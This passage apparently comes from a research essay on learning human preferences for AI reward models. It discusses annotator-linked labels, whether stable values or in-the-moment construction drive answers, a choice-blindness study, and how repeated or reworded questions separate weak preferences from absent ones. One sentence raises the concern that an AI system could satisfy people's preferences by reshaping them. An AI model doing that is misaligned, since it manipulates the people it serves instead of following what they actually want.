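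A learner can infer some context that nobody recorded if it knows which labels came from the same person. In the coding example, everyone who prefers bare code to a tutorial also prefers it to commented code. If each person labeled both comparisons, the learner could find this pattern and infer that there are two groups of users. With one anonymous label per person, it can tell only that 60% of the labels in each comparison favor bare code, which would also happen if every user had the same weak preference.

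Movva and colleagues used labels linked to individual annotators to learn each person's formatting preferences. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one preference from up to 16 of a person's conversations slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices.

Other context leaves little trace. A developer usually can't tell which consideration came to the annotator's mind first, whether they were thinking of a hospital or a hobby, or whether they had any opinion before seeing the question. Response times don't show this either.

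### Whether stable values lie behind the answers

On one view, people have stable values, and context only changes what those values recommend. The programmer who wants short code at the weekend and well-tested code for the hospital may always want programs to be as reliable as their use requires. Arzberger and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same idea of fairness requires avoiding opposite kinds of error. If fairness means doing the best for those who are worst off, a lender should be especially careful not to approve loans that people can't repay, while a hospital should be especially careful not to miss a diagnosis.

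If this view is right, context is just another input to the reward function. A learner could find the stable value by collecting labels in enough different situations and recording what differed between them.

On the other view, people often form their values while answering. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. An AI system would then help create the signals it learns from, and could satisfy people's preferences by changing them. Arzberger and colleagues are closer to this view than their fairness example suggests, because they also think a value's meaning and relative importance develop in response to each situation.

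Wu's experiment on *choice blindness* offers some evidence for this second view. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and told them it was the one they had chosen. They didn't report the swap in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Wu also cites earlier studies in which false feedback about people's choices changed their later preferences for faces and their voting intentions.

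But people can prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and later forget which one they chose. The page showed only the swapped answer, so participants couldn't compare the two again. Some explanations matched the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment is better evidence that people forget their choices, or don't object when shown the wrong one, than that they had no reason for choosing.

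The two views may be right about different questions. Most people probably have a settled opinion about whether an assistant should help someone hurt a child, but few have one about the best reply to "Hello". Suppose someone's choices depend reliably on both the hospital and the wording of the question. A developer who wants the assistant to respond only to the hospital is then making a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, though an easy one to accept.

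### What repeated and reworded questions could settle

Asking a question twice can't distinguish weak preferences from missing ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices 68% of the time overall. Perhaps they had a weak preference in every pair and followed it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or perhaps they had a firm preference in 36% of pairs and chose at random in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. The table shows how often all of a person's answers about a pair would match under each explanation, if their answers were independent:

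| Times asked | Weak preference in every pair | Firm preference in 36%, none in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% |
| 10 | 11% | 36% |

Asking each question ten times would clearly distinguish between the explanations, but people would start to remember their answers. Developers would have to spread the questions over a long period or use different pairs that raise the same issue.

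Rewording a question can show whether the wording affects the answer, but not which answer better reflects what the person wants. A developer could show both reactor prompts together to people who rated them 100 and 0, and ask for a new rating. Comparing the prompts might itself create an opinion, so the developer could vary which one people see first. If people settle on similar ratings regardless of the order, and keep to them weeks later, they probably already had a standard but applied it unevenly. If their final rating depends on the order, the way the question was asked helped shape that rating.
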